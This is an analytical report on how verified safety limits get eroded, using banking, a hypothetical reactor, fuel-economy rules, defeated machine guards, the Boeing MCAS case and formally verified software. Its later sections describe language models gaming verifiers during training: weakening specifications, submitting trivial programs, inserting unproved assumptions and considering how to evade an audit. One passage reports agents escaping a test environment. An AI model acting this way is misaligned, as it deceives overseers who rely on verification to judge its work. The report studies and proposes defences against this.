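When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate did not change significantly. The gap came from new loans. Defaults exceeded the estimates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, for loans issued in the year after the reform than for those issued in the year before it. This pattern suggests something subtler than banks fiddling the figures. Behn and colleagues compare it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it.

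This could happen in one way through what the model leaves out. Suppose two companies have similar accounts, so the model gives both a 0.4 per cent chance of default, but the loan officer knows that one is about to lose its biggest customer. The officer lends to that company anyway, at a higher interest rate, because the loan needs no more capital than the safe one. Nobody has altered the model, but its estimates, which were right on average for the companies that banks used to lend to, are too low for the ones that banks now have a reason to pick.

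A reactor controller that searches millions of settings can exploit whatever the model leaves out. If slower stirring saves money but produces hotter spots, and the model does not include stirring, the controller will end up stirring slowly. The ε that engineers measured on ordinary settings would then be too low for the settings the controller chooses, and the verified envelope would contain more dangerous behaviour than it did when they wrote the model.

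The model-based rules had benefits. They ended the flat weight that rewarded risky lending, and the banks that used them increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to other banks, which may have helped some good companies. Behn and colleagues do not weigh these benefits against the costs. They find that the mismatch was worse when banks estimated more of the inputs themselves. It was weaker for the very few companies with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with that rating.

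Regulators later reduced the banks' discretion. One proposal would have curbed internal models so sharply that GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* described it as an attempt to abolish them. The final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, kept the models but required a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. It also stopped banks from using the most permissive version of the approach for lending to large companies.

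A floor like this would suit the reactor. If the allowance for hot spots could never fall below 72.5 per cent of its original value, it would always be at least 7.25 °C, and revising it could not raise the permitted average above 342.75 °C. The drawback is that the plant could not benefit fully if hot spots really did turn out to be smaller.

*Rational blinders*, a theoretical paper on bank regulation, describes a bank that knows better than its regulator which models are correct. If the regulator responds to doubts about the models only by raising capital requirements, it could make matters worse, because more banks may adopt optimistic models to get round the requirements. The reactor has the same problem. If a worried regulator cut S by 5 °C, the permitted average would fall to 335 °C, and each degree trimmed from the hot-spot allowance would be worth £1,300 a day instead of £1,200.

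### Putting doubt into the model

Dalrymple and colleagues know that models can be wrong, and ask that a world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects by allowing for everything that could happen and some things that probably could not. If cooling water arrives at between 12 and 18 °C, for example, the model might allow any temperature from 5 to 25 °C, and a proof for the wide range also covers the narrow one.

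They suggest treating people in a similar way. It may be impossible to build a precise model of human behaviour that anyone can understand, so the world model can instead list the things each person might do, without giving probabilities. The verifier then has to check the specification against all of them rather than predict which one will happen.

Somebody has to decide which actions the world model treats as possible. If the night shift might turn off the cooling water at full heat, almost no useful temperature passes. The engineers therefore exclude some actions, and each exclusion enlarges the verified envelope. Caution also rules out useful operation. Every item in a deliberately cautious model exaggerates something, so anyone who wants to relax the model can pick an item and truthfully show that it is too pessimistic. JPMorgan's staff thought the old VaR model was too pessimistic in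 this way.

Engineers can also use several models at once, each with a probability. Suppose they think there is a 90 per cent chance that hot spots reach at most 5 °C above the average, a 9 per cent chance that they reach 8 °C, and a 1 per cent chance that they reach 12 °C. If the specification must hold with 99 per cent probability, the verifier has to allow for 8 °C and the limit is 342 °C. The managers can no longer get a limit of 345 °C just by choosing the 5 °C model, because they would need evidence that raised its probability from 90 to 99 per cent.

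This makes the doubt explicit and gives good evidence a gradual effect. It cannot give weight to a mechanism that nobody has thought of, such as a blocked channel that produces hot spots of 30 °C. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want models to handle both uncertainty that people can express as probabilities and uncertainty that they cannot. They also warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and a larger envelope takes the plant into such situations.

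The paper's most ambitious idea is to use models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. Managers would then have much less to argue about, because they cannot revise those laws. They would still have some discretion, because physics does not determine how thick the deposits in this particular vessel are. Similarly, in the paper's own example, whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells as well as on physics.

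To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they reply that the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models should be possible too. This is a good reply but an incomplete one, because a system with a plan only needs to predict the consequences of that plan, whereas a verifier needs a model that is right about every behaviour it permits.

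### Checking the model against events

The obvious remedy for a bad model is to compare its predictions with what happens. Losses should exceed a 95% VaR estimate on about one trading day in twenty. If the estimate is half what it should be and losses follow a bell curve, they exceed it on about one day in five, so a month of trading should be enough to raise suspicion.

Comparing estimated risk with actual losses is little use, however, when the people who want a low estimate also report the losses. Senate investigators found that JPMorgan's traders had priced their positions in a way that made their losses look smaller, and the bank later reduced its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

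Someone must also act on the comparison. The German banks had to validate their models every year, yet the underestimates persisted through every year of the study. Small portfolios may explain part of this. A bank with 200 borrowers and a model that predicts a 1 per cent default rate expects two defaults a year. If the true rate is 1.75 per cent, it will see three or four in a typical year, which it can put down to bad luck. Behn and colleagues found the pattern by combining the records of many banks, and a single bank has neither the data nor much reason to look for it.

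Dalrymple and colleagues want run-time monitoring, an automatic check on the world model that removes the need for anyone to decide. In the reactor, probes would measure the hot spots continuously. If any reading was more than 5 °C above the average, the monitor would shut the reactor down and restore the old allowance of 10 °C until engineers had investigated.

The monitor reverses the usual burden of proof, because the higher temperature lasts only as long as the measurements support it. Without the monitor, someone who suspects that the new allowance is wrong has to persuade the managers to give up £2.1 million a year.

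The monitor would also trip when little is wrong, about once a month with the readings the consultant found. If each shutdown cost a day's profit at 345 °C, or £69,750, the company would lose about £840,000 a year. Raising the trip point from 5 to 6 °C would cut the shutdowns to one every three or four years and save nearly all of that money. But the hottest point could then reach 351 °C without a response, one degree above the specified limit. The managers would probably then propose a change that lets the higher trip point pass verification.

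Defenders of monitoring can reply that this is at least a visible number with a physical meaning, and that a regulator could require the trip point to equal the allowance in the model. That would help, because if the company wanted fewer shutdowns, it would also have to raise the allowance to 6 °C, which would lower the permitted average to 344 °C.

Monitoring works well for hot spots because a reading of 6 °C above average contradicts the model long before the vessel runs away, so the plant has time to shut down. Monitoring gives no such warning about assumptions that ordinary running doesn't test. For example, if the model assumes that the backup pump will start within ten seconds when the main pump fails, the first observation that contradicts this may come during the accident.

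### Why rare catastrophes leave little data

The German banks could at least count defaults, which happen every year, but their capital is also supposed to cover much rarer events. Regulators designed the Basel formula so that a bank could absorb its loan losses in all but about one year in a thousand, and no bank has comparable records going back that far.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They say its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles, if driving conditions stay the same. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without failing. At 95 per cent confidence, the record shows only that the rate is below about three per million miles. Other drivers may also change how they behave once they get used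 to the cars, perhaps by driving more aggressively around them, and the test miles would then no longer represent the conditions the cars face.

Engineers usually estimate the risk of a rare disaster from the rates of more common failures that together would cause it. The plant's figure of one in 10,000 assumed that its two safeguards, each out of action one per cent of the time, fail independently. A few hundred tests can check the one per cent, but independence is much harder to check. If one failure in twenty comes from a shared cause, such as a flood or a technician who makes the same mistake twice, both safeguards are out about one time in 1,700, nearly six times as often as the model predicts.

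Assuming independence is therefore an easy way to enlarge a verified envelope, because it turns two modest failure rates into a tiny combined one. A plant may run for decades without producing evidence against the assumption. Weekly inspections at one plant would find both safeguards out of action about once every 33 years if they share causes of failure, and about once every 190 years if they do not. If fifty similar plants pooled their inspection records, the records would show a double failure about every eight months with shared causes and every four years without them, so after several years the operators could tell which model was right. This works only if the plants are alike and their owners are willing to report failures that hurt nobody.

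## Moving activity outside what the verifier covers

The managers can run the reactor hotter without changing S or h if some of its operation doesn't have to pass the verifier. The proof covers only the settings that the controller chooses for this reactor, so it doesn't cover heat added in other ways or equipment that the company classifies as something else.

The company could exempt a mode of operation, for example by running start-up without the verifier while the vessel warms. It could reclassify activity by moving part of the reaction into the heated pipe that feeds the vessel and calling the pipe a heater. A technician could bypass the safeguard by opening a steam valve by hand. The company could also switch to a faster catalyst but keep using the engineers' analysis of the old one. In all four cases, the limit is still 340 °C and the verifier's log shows full compliance.

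### When a car counts as a truck

American fuel-economy rules show how much can depend on a definition. Since the 1978 model year, each carmaker's new cars have had to average a minimum number of miles per gallon. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the minimum was 27.5 for cars and 20.7 for light trucks, a class meant for pickups and vans.

The definition of a light truck depended on a vehicle's features, not how its owner used it. A passenger vehicle could count as a light truck if its rear seats came out to leave a flat floor, or if it had four-wheel drive and enough ground clearance. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, which most buyers would have called a small car, qualified because of its removable seats and flat floor. Subaru raised the Outback's ground clearance for the 2005 model year so that it would qualify.

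Suppose a company sells 70,000 small cars that do 30 miles per gallon, 30,000 estate cars that do 22, and 100,000 pickups that do 20.5. The rules average the fuel used per mile, so the average for the cars is

100,000 / (70,000/30 + 30,000/22) = 27.0.

The company fails both tests. It then modifies the estate cars slightly so that they count as trucks, without changing their fuel consumption.

| Average miles per gallon | Estates count as cars | Estates count as trucks | Minimum |
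|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 27.0 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Light trucks | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| All vehicles | 23.3 | 23.3 | None |

Both averages rise because the estates were the least efficient of the cars but are more efficient than the pickups. The company now passes both tests, although its vehicles burn as much fuel as before.

Light trucks grew from about a fifth of new American vehicles in the mid-1970s to about half in the early 2000s. The rules don't account for all of that growth. Petrol was cheap for much of the period, many families liked sport utility vehicles, and a 25 per cent import tariff protected American pickups from foreign competition. Subaru's change is better evidence that the definition itself affected what companies built, though one model isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect. The regulator also tightened the definition, moving many two-wheel-drive sport utility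 vehicles into the car class from the 2011 model year.

The bottom row of the table has no minimum, but it is the only row that reclassification cannot improve. A similar figure for the reactor would be the combined heat released by the vessel and the feed pipe.

### Start-up modes and defeated guards

The engineers have a good reason to exempt start-up. A warming vessel heats unevenly, so the 10 °C allowance for hot spots is wrong until the temperature settles. They let the operators run start-up themselves and define it as lasting until the average temperature has held steady for six hours. At first it takes half a day each month. Later the operators notice that start-up never ends if they change the setting slightly every few hours, and they spend three days a month at 350 °C.

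Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of runaway is one in a million for a day of verified running and one in 10,000 for a day of start-up. The monthly risk is about 8 in 100,000 with half a day of start-up in a 30-day month, and about 33 in 100,000 with three days. If the engineers then made verified running ten times safer, the risk would fall only to about 30 in 100,000, because nearly all of it comes from start-up, which they do not verify.

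They could instead verify start-up with a separate model. If hot spots in a warming vessel can be 25 °C above the average, the verifier would limit the average to 350 − 25 = 325 °C until the temperature evens out. The plant earns about £20,000 a day less at 325 °C than at 340 °C, so the operators would want start-up to be short.

Factory machines show what can happen when designers don't provide a suitable mode. Many presses and lathes have a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens the door. In effect, the control system guarantees that the tool never moves while the switch reads "open". Workers get around this by fixing a spare actuator, the part normally attached to the door, into the switch. The control system then registers a closed door, so the guarantee still holds even when the tool is moving next to a worker's hands.

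The accident insurers for German industry tried to find out how common this was. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) used 940 questionnaires rather than inspections of every firm, since the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000. About 65 per cent of the questionnaires came from the insurers' inspectors and workplace safety specialists, and the rest from other people attending training courses. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37 per cent of safeguards on machines were out of action permanently or some of the time. The firms' own safety specialists put the figure at a little under a third.

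When the researchers asked why people did it, 43 per cent of the reasons concerned time, including working faster (22 per cent), pressure to perform (14 per cent) and raising production (7 per cent). These are the cost and effort pressures in Rasmussen's model, acting on a limit that a machine enforces.

Inspectors also filled in detailed questionnaires on 202 machines on which they had found a defeated safeguard or been told of one. Of these machines, 58 per cent dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main problem. European standards already required switches that people could not easily defeat by hand or with everyday objects such as screws, keys and coins.

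The 37 per cent figure is an average of opinions. People who deal with accidents may overestimate how common the causes are, but they may also never hear about some of the tampering. The figure is good evidence that tampering was widespread, but an unreliable estimate of its extent.

A later survey found a lower figure, but the two are hard to compare. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports responses from 839 people between 2020 and 2022, after the insurers advertised the survey at trade fairs, in journals and on social media. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and temporarily on the rest. The earlier survey counted safeguards rather than machines. If every machine has four guards and workers defeat one on each, the share is 25 per cent of guards but 100 per cent of machines. Counting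 machines therefore usually gives a higher figure, so the fall from 37 to 27 per cent may understate the improvement. But the 2006 survey concerned metalworking, and the newer figure for wood and metal firms was 39.6 per cent of machines, so any improvement in the most comparable part of industry was probably modest.

The later survey is more useful on when people defeat safeguards. Respondents could name several tasks, and 63 per cent chose finding and clearing faults, 52 per cent setting up and adjusting, and 51 per cent repairs. Workers doing these jobs often need to watch the machine move, which is impossible if it cannot move with the door open. DGUV concluded that workers have an incentive to defeat the guard if the manufacturer provides no adequate safe operating mode for the task. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) had given much the same explanation. More than a fifth of the later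 respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat safeguards, and a few said that machines had arrived with the spare actuators.

Operators without an exemption may therefore use a bypass instead. If the reactor's verifier enforced the ordinary rules during start-up and the vessel could not warm up under them, the operators would learn to use the steam valve, and would then know how to use it on other days.

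Managers matter too. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of the tampering. People had defeated safeguards on 33 per cent of machines where managers tolerated it, and still on 22.9 per cent where they did not. Some of that difference could arise because managers are more likely to know about tampering where it is common.

The guards are stronger evidence for relocation than the F-16's collision-avoidance system is against it, because a machine fitter gains something by getting past the limit, such as finishing a repair twenty minutes sooner, and a pilot does not. But there is no evidence that the total danger was as high as it would have been without the guards, since most safeguards were still working and workers restored many of the others after the awkward job was done.

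### An analysis that the aircraft had outgrown

An analysis can also remain in force after the system it describes has changed, as happened with MCAS, the software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes described earlier, which killed 346 people.

Barkett and colleagues trace the MCAS software to competition with Airbus, which had announced a more efficient version of its A320. Modifying the 737 was quicker and cheaper for Boeing than designing a new aircraft, and regulators could approve the result as a variant of an existing type, which spared airlines costly simulator training. But the larger new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate.

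In the early design, the software could move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised this limit to about 2.5 degrees and extended the software's use to lower speeds. US investigators later found that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the aircraft. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

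The FAA had also delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees acting as its authorised representatives, and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers when they raised concerns. Engineers who had seen the larger figure might have asked what would happen if the single sensor failed. But they might also have asked this about the smaller figure and been satisfied with the answer, so an up-to-date document might not have prevented the crashes.

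Commercial pressure clearly shaped the aircraft, but it is harder to tell whether it also caused the gap in the paperwork, since large projects lose track of changes for more ordinary reasons too. An outdated analysis differs from the other three routes because people have to decide to reclassify a car or jam a switch, while an analysis goes out of date if everyone just continues their own work.

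Formal verification should do better here than a paper analysis, because a proof about a program applies only to that exact program. If somebody changes 0.6 to 2.5 in the code, the proof has to pass the checker again. The difficulty is with changes outside the program. If the reactor company's new catalyst produces hot spots 25 °C above the average, the hottest point reaches 365 °C at an average of 340 °C. The controller's code is the same, so nothing prompts anyone to check the proof again, even though its conclusion that no point exceeds 350 °C is now false. Run-time monitoring of the hot spots would catch this, if the company had installed it.

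### Faults in verified software

Verified software is the closest thing to a direct test of where faults remain once a proof covers part of a system. The most detailed study is of distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on the data, which is notoriously hard to implement correctly.

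In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with lost and duplicated messages and failed disk operations. They spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol faults.

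| Where the fault lay | Number found | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Specification | 2 | A check that could never fail, because it tested a condition already known to be true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool that reported any program as correct if the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer | 11 | A server that deleted its old backup before it had saved the new one |

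The shim is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system. The specification, shim and supporting tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, but nine of the eleven shim faults could make a server crash or hang. In several cases the proof relied on a guarantee that the shim did not provide. For example, Chapar's protocol needed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated old update could overwrite a newer one.

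One fault appeared in code that the tools generated from a verified program. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and tried to catch up, the leading server ran out of a kind of working memory and crashed. The proof covered what the code would compute but not how much memory it would need.

To see what verification might be preventing, Fonseca and colleagues also sorted 555 bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Twelve concerned the protocols, and each system had at least one. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the widely used systems are much larger, do far more and have many more users. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after eight months of searching is impressive, since a single year of reports included protocol bugs in all four mature systems, which have large teams.

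In the same figures, protocol faults were about 2 per cent of the reports, while storage and management tools accounted for 70 per cent. Protocol faults may be among the worst, but a company that verified its protocol perfectly would still have to deal with the other 543 reports.

Fonseca and colleagues explain the empty row in the table by redundancy. A verified part can fail in a way the proof was supposed to exclude only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. If the chance of the first is 10 per cent and the chance that the second hides it is 5 per cent, both happen 0.5 per cent of the time. This assumes the mistakes are independent, but a programmer who misunderstands the task may make the same mistake in both the code and the specification.

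Compilers, which translate programs into instructions that a processor can run, show a similar pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. A tester can compile each program with several compilers and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler must be wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

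One of the compilers tested with Csmith, a tool that generates test programs, was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning. According to Fonseca and colleagues, eleven of the bugs found were in CompCert. But *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), a blog post, quotes the study as reporting that CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs found in every other compiler. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. That result covers only the kinds of program that Csmith generates, and a programmer might write another kind.

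*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) attributes two of CompCert's bugs to an incomplete specification. According to *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), one of them was in the compiler's model of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit the size of a number written inside an instruction. The real processor does limit it, so the proof was sound for the modeled processor but not for the real one.

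### Specifications that permit too much

Goldweber and colleagues then looked for faults in specifications alone. Their simplest example is a program that sorts a list of numbers. A beginner might specify only that each number in the output must be no larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

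Nobody can prove that a specification matches what people wanted, so the researchers tested for mismatches. In one method, they made a small change to the specification and reran the old proof. If the proof still passed with a stricter specification, the original permitted behaviour that the program never shows. A person then decided whether that behaviour would be harmful. The researchers also wrote small proofs about particular cases, such as whether the specification would accept a given wrong answer.

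They tried this on six real systems verified in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and found ten specification faults, at least one in each system. Two were in an encryption library that Amazon Web Services uses as a reference. Its specification would have accepted an encryption program that returned a single zero byte for any input. A file server's specification would have accepted a server that always reported an error.

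The encryption code appeared correct, and so did the code behind the three other faults that the same automatic check found. A loose specification does no harm while the program is more correct than the specification requires. It becomes dangerous when somebody later rewrites the program to make it faster and relies on the proof to catch mistakes. Silva and colleagues point out that this matters more now that language models also write specifications.

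Three of the ten faults were in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on new entries in a blockchain even if some of them cheat. The specification's description of cheating wrongly prevented cheating participants from reusing certain signatures they had received, and wrongly let them forge signatures from honest ones. A third fault, in an unfinished function, also allowed too much. The faults partly cancelled out, so the proof passed. When the researchers corrected the first fault, the proof failed, and they could construct an attack that broke the safety property.

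In this report's terms, this was a fault in the world model, because a description of an attacker is a description of the world. Such a fault can be hard to spot. Here, a reviewer who noticed only that the cheats were too powerful might have concluded that the proof was cautious.

The researchers were not experts in the systems they tested, and finding the file server's fault took them an hour or two. Six systems are too few to estimate how common such faults are in verified software. But the researchers found one in every system with little effort, so there are probably many more to find.

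### Whether pressure put the faults there

These studies show that verification left almost no faults in the verified parts, and that the remaining faults lay in specifications, interfaces and assumptions. This pattern can arise without any errors moving there from the verified parts. Suppose a system has 20 faults in its protocol and 16 in everything else. If verification removes the 20, the share of faults outside the protocol rises from 44 to 100 per cent, but the number outside is still 16. Relocation would raise that number above 16.

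Testing for that would require comparing the shim layers of verified systems with similar code in unverified ones, or following a single system before and after verification. None of these studies did either. A team that spends two years on a proof might have less time to test its disk code, which would increase faults outside the verified code. It might equally write better disk code, because the proof required it to list what the code had to do. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems and no shim faults, which fits the second possibility better, but one system is weak evidence.

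The motives also differ from those at the reactor. The three distributed systems were research prototypes, and their developers had no production target that a narrower proof would have helped them meet. They still had a reason to prove less, because each extra property takes more work. This pressure is probably common, but it cannot be measured by counting faults.

IronFleet's specification fault shows how a term can narrow without obvious pressure. The system was supposed to be linearizable, meaning roughly that its many computers behave like one computer that handles requests one at a time. Fonseca and colleagues thought this should include carrying out each request exactly once. Otherwise, a customer who resends a payment after a network failure might be charged twice. The developers understood the term more narrowly and had known that the specification left this property out. Their program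 did prevent duplicates, but it still passed verification after Fonseca's team changed seven lines to switch that protection off.

The developers responded by adding a code comment stating what the specification did not cover, which was honest and would help anyone who read it. A company that made money from duplicate payments would have found the narrow reading convenient, and the proof would have looked the same.

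Attackers, by contrast, look for whatever a proof leaves out. Very few servers fall 500,000 requests behind by accident, but someone who had read about the fault might try to cause it. An AI system searching for ways to reach a goal could do the same without intending harm. Barkett and colleagues note that in July 2026, AI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another company's live systems.

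## When AI systems write or propose the specification

To raise the limit, the reactor's managers need an engineer to write a study, a committee to approve it, and someone to change the number. A language model that writes verified software can produce the program, the proof and the specification together. The constrained system then writes part of its own constraint, and it can try thousands of versions without having to persuade anyone.

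Training can reward a model for weakening the specification. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks, score each attempt automatically, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. A program verifier is an attractive scorer because it covers every possible input, while ordinary tests cover only a sample. But it accepts any program that meets its specification, so a model that can edit the specification can score well either by writing a better program or by making the specification easier to meet.

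### A sorting program that returns an empty list

The beginner's sorting specification requires only ordered output, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An added requirement can easily rule out some wrong programs but not others. In the table, the input is the list 2, 1, 1, and each row adds a requirement to the ones above it.

| Requirement added | Wrong output that still passes |
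|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in it comes from the input | 2, 2, 2 |
| Every number in the input appears in it | 1, 2, 2 |
| Each number appears as often as in the input | None (only 1, 1, 2 passes) |

The first four requirements together look like a definition of sorting. They do define sorting for any list without repeated numbers, so a reviewer who tried a few such lists would find nothing wrong.

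*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways a model can get a worthless program past a verifier, both of which leave the requirements on the output unchanged. One is to tighten the precondition, which states what inputs the guarantee covers. If the precondition for a sorting program requires the list to be in order already, a program that returns it unchanged passes. If no input can meet the precondition, every program passes, because there is no case in which it could fail. Computer scientists call such a specification vacuous. The other way is to insert an assumption, a statement that the verifier accepts without proof.

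Each of these edits corresponds to a way of enlarging the reactor's verified envelope. Loosening the output requirements is like raising S. Adding an unproved assumption is like cutting the hot-spot allowance h without measuring anything. Tightening a precondition is like running the reactor outside the scope part of the time.

In AlphaVerus, a 2024 system, a language model translated verified programs from one programming language to another and learned from its successful translations. The system already needed a separate step to filter out misaligned specifications and programs.

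### Goodhart's law in a training run

Goodhart's law, which Behn and colleagues applied to the German banks' default estimates, comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in a 1975 work on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control.

The law applies to verification because rewarding a verifier's approval creates an incentive to write useless specifications. Without that reward, few people would bother to write them, so most programs that pass are probably good.

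Suppose that a model's honest attempts at a task pass verification 20 per cent of the time, and that when it weakens the specification, its wrong programs pass 95 per cent of the time. At first it weakens one specification in 100, perhaps by accident. Each round of training then makes each approach more common in proportion to how often it passes.

| Round | Attempts that weaken the specification | Attempts that pass | Correct programs |
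|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 19% |
| 2 | 19% | 34% | 16% |
| 3 | 52% | 59% | 10% |
| 4 | 84% | 83% | 3% |
| 5 | 96% | 92% | 1% |

Someone watching only the pass rate would see it more than quadruple and miss that the model had almost stopped producing correct programs. This would happen faster on harder tasks. If honest attempts passed only 2 per cent of the time, the weakened specifications would reach 96 per cent in two rounds instead of five.

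The numbers are invented and real training is messier, but the example shows why this kind of drift can happen without anyone intending it. It also shows that Goodhart's law does no harm when the specification is complete. The only way to pass the complete sorting specification is to sort, so more pressure to pass produces more sorting.

### What a model did with weak specifications

In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) found a model exploiting such gaps. Tan trained a small language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The tasks were programming exercises, each with a fixed specification. The model earned full credit if its program verified and a little if it only compiled.

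The average score on exercises held back from training rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. But the programs were suspiciously short, and they became more alike as training went on. Tan inspected the five held-back exercises for which the system had saved the model's answers. In one, called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model's program passed verification by returning zero every time.

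In another, the task was to calculate how much of a farm remained after some land had been taken up. The specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program only called that function. The program is correct, so it is a poor training exercise rather than a dangerous program. The cowbell program is wrong whenever the true answer is not zero.

Five exercises can show how the model earned its score but are too few to measure how much of the improvement came from gaps. Tan then had another language model rate every available exercise for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and filtering by those ratings cut the collection from 2,334 to 1,149. Training on the filtered exercises produced a peak score of only 0.247 and a final score of 0.097. The filter removed easy exercises as well as faulty ones, and the source of the exercises and the format of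 the answers also changed, so the gaps do not explain the whole drop.

Honest training was still possible, and it raised the share of held-back exercises that a larger model verified from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent. The model could make up to four attempts and see the verifier's error messages between them.

In the cowbell case, the model used a gap already in the specification, which nobody had changed, much as German banks chose different borrowers under an unchanged risk model. Models can also weaken specifications that they write themselves, as in two 2026 studies cited by Ma and colleagues, where models wrote both the specifications and the code.

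Translation can also weaken specifications. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, used language models to translate specifications between programming languages. They had another model check the translations, partly to catch any that replaced a complicated requirement with one that is always true. In a random sample checked by hand, they still found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost something in translation, and in others the human author had left something out.

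A training run may shift the definition of what counts as safe in days, a change that takes organisations years. Boeing expanded the authority of its MCAS software over a development programme, and European ministers exceeded scientific advice over successive annual negotiations. Ma and colleagues' run with a 35-billion-parameter model took about a week. No committee reviews the changes during a run, and a developer who looks only at the average score sees only improvement.

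The evidence for this reading is incomplete. Experiments show that models exploit weak specifications and sometimes write them, but none of these experiments let a model rewrite its own specification throughout training and measured how quickly the specification weakened. The speed in the table of invented numbers is therefore a guess.

### Freezing the specification

An obvious countermeasure is to stop the model from editing the specification. Ma and colleagues tested this with models of 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. In the main task, the model received a Dafny specification and wrote both the program and the proof. It had up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the errors, try the program on an input and submit an answer.

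Every submission also went through an audit. One check compared its specification with the original and did not allow the model to weaken, strengthen, drop or add any clause. Another looked for unproved assumptions and similar workarounds. The audit could overrule the verifier, and cheating scored lower than an honest failure.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Passes with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
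| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Passes only because the specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| No submission at all | −1.5 |
| Relies on an unproved assumption | −2 or lower |

Penalties matter because an audit can miss weakened specifications. In the invented example above, suppose a weakened specification scores nothing when the audit catches it. Honest work then scores better on average only if the audit catches more than 79 per cent of cheats, or 98 per cent on harder tasks, where honest attempts succeed just 2 per cent of the time. If each caught cheat instead loses as many points as a success gains, the audit has to catch only about 39 per cent, or 49 per cent on the harder tasks.

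The approach raised the largest model's success rate from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent on programs held back from training in DafnyBench, a standard collection of Dafny programs. The share of submissions that failed the audit began between 10 and 45 per cent, depending on the size of the model, and fell in every DafnyBench run, almost to zero for the largest model. The audit, the verifier and the rest of the scoring together took up only about a sixth of each training step.

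The starting figures overstate how often the models tried to weaken a specification. In a second task, the model had to complete the proof without changing the code, so the audit also rejected code changes. One model failed because it had replaced one kind of loop with another, which doesn't change what the program does.

In another failure, on its third attempt at the same task, the model submitted an essentially empty file, and the verifier reported success. The audit gave the submission −0.6, whereas the verifier's verdict alone would have earned 2.4. The model had been working out a legitimate proof step just before, so the empty file was probably a slip. In training, a scorer without the audit would have reinforced it anyway.

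Ma and colleagues also compared their method with a simple pass-or-fail score, which reached 71.0 per cent. That score also rewarded only sound proofs, so the comparison does not show what the models would have done without an audit.

The other reading is that this form of relocation is unusually easy to block, which is largely right for edits. Nobody could lock a fishing quota or a bank's risk model against the people who used it, but a few lines of code can check whether a file has changed. A model still has other ways to get a bad program accepted.

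Comparing the submission with the original is a complete check, because the original is on file and any difference can be found. The search for unproved assumptions uses a list of forbidden constructions, so it can miss any that aren't listed. In one task, the model worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy and inserted an assumption to make the proof succeed. The verifier reported that everything was proved. The audit penalised the inserted assumption, and in the next turn the model considered whether different wording would get past the check.

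Freezing a specification also preserves any fault it started with. The cowbell specification was frozen, and it still accepted a program that always returned zero.

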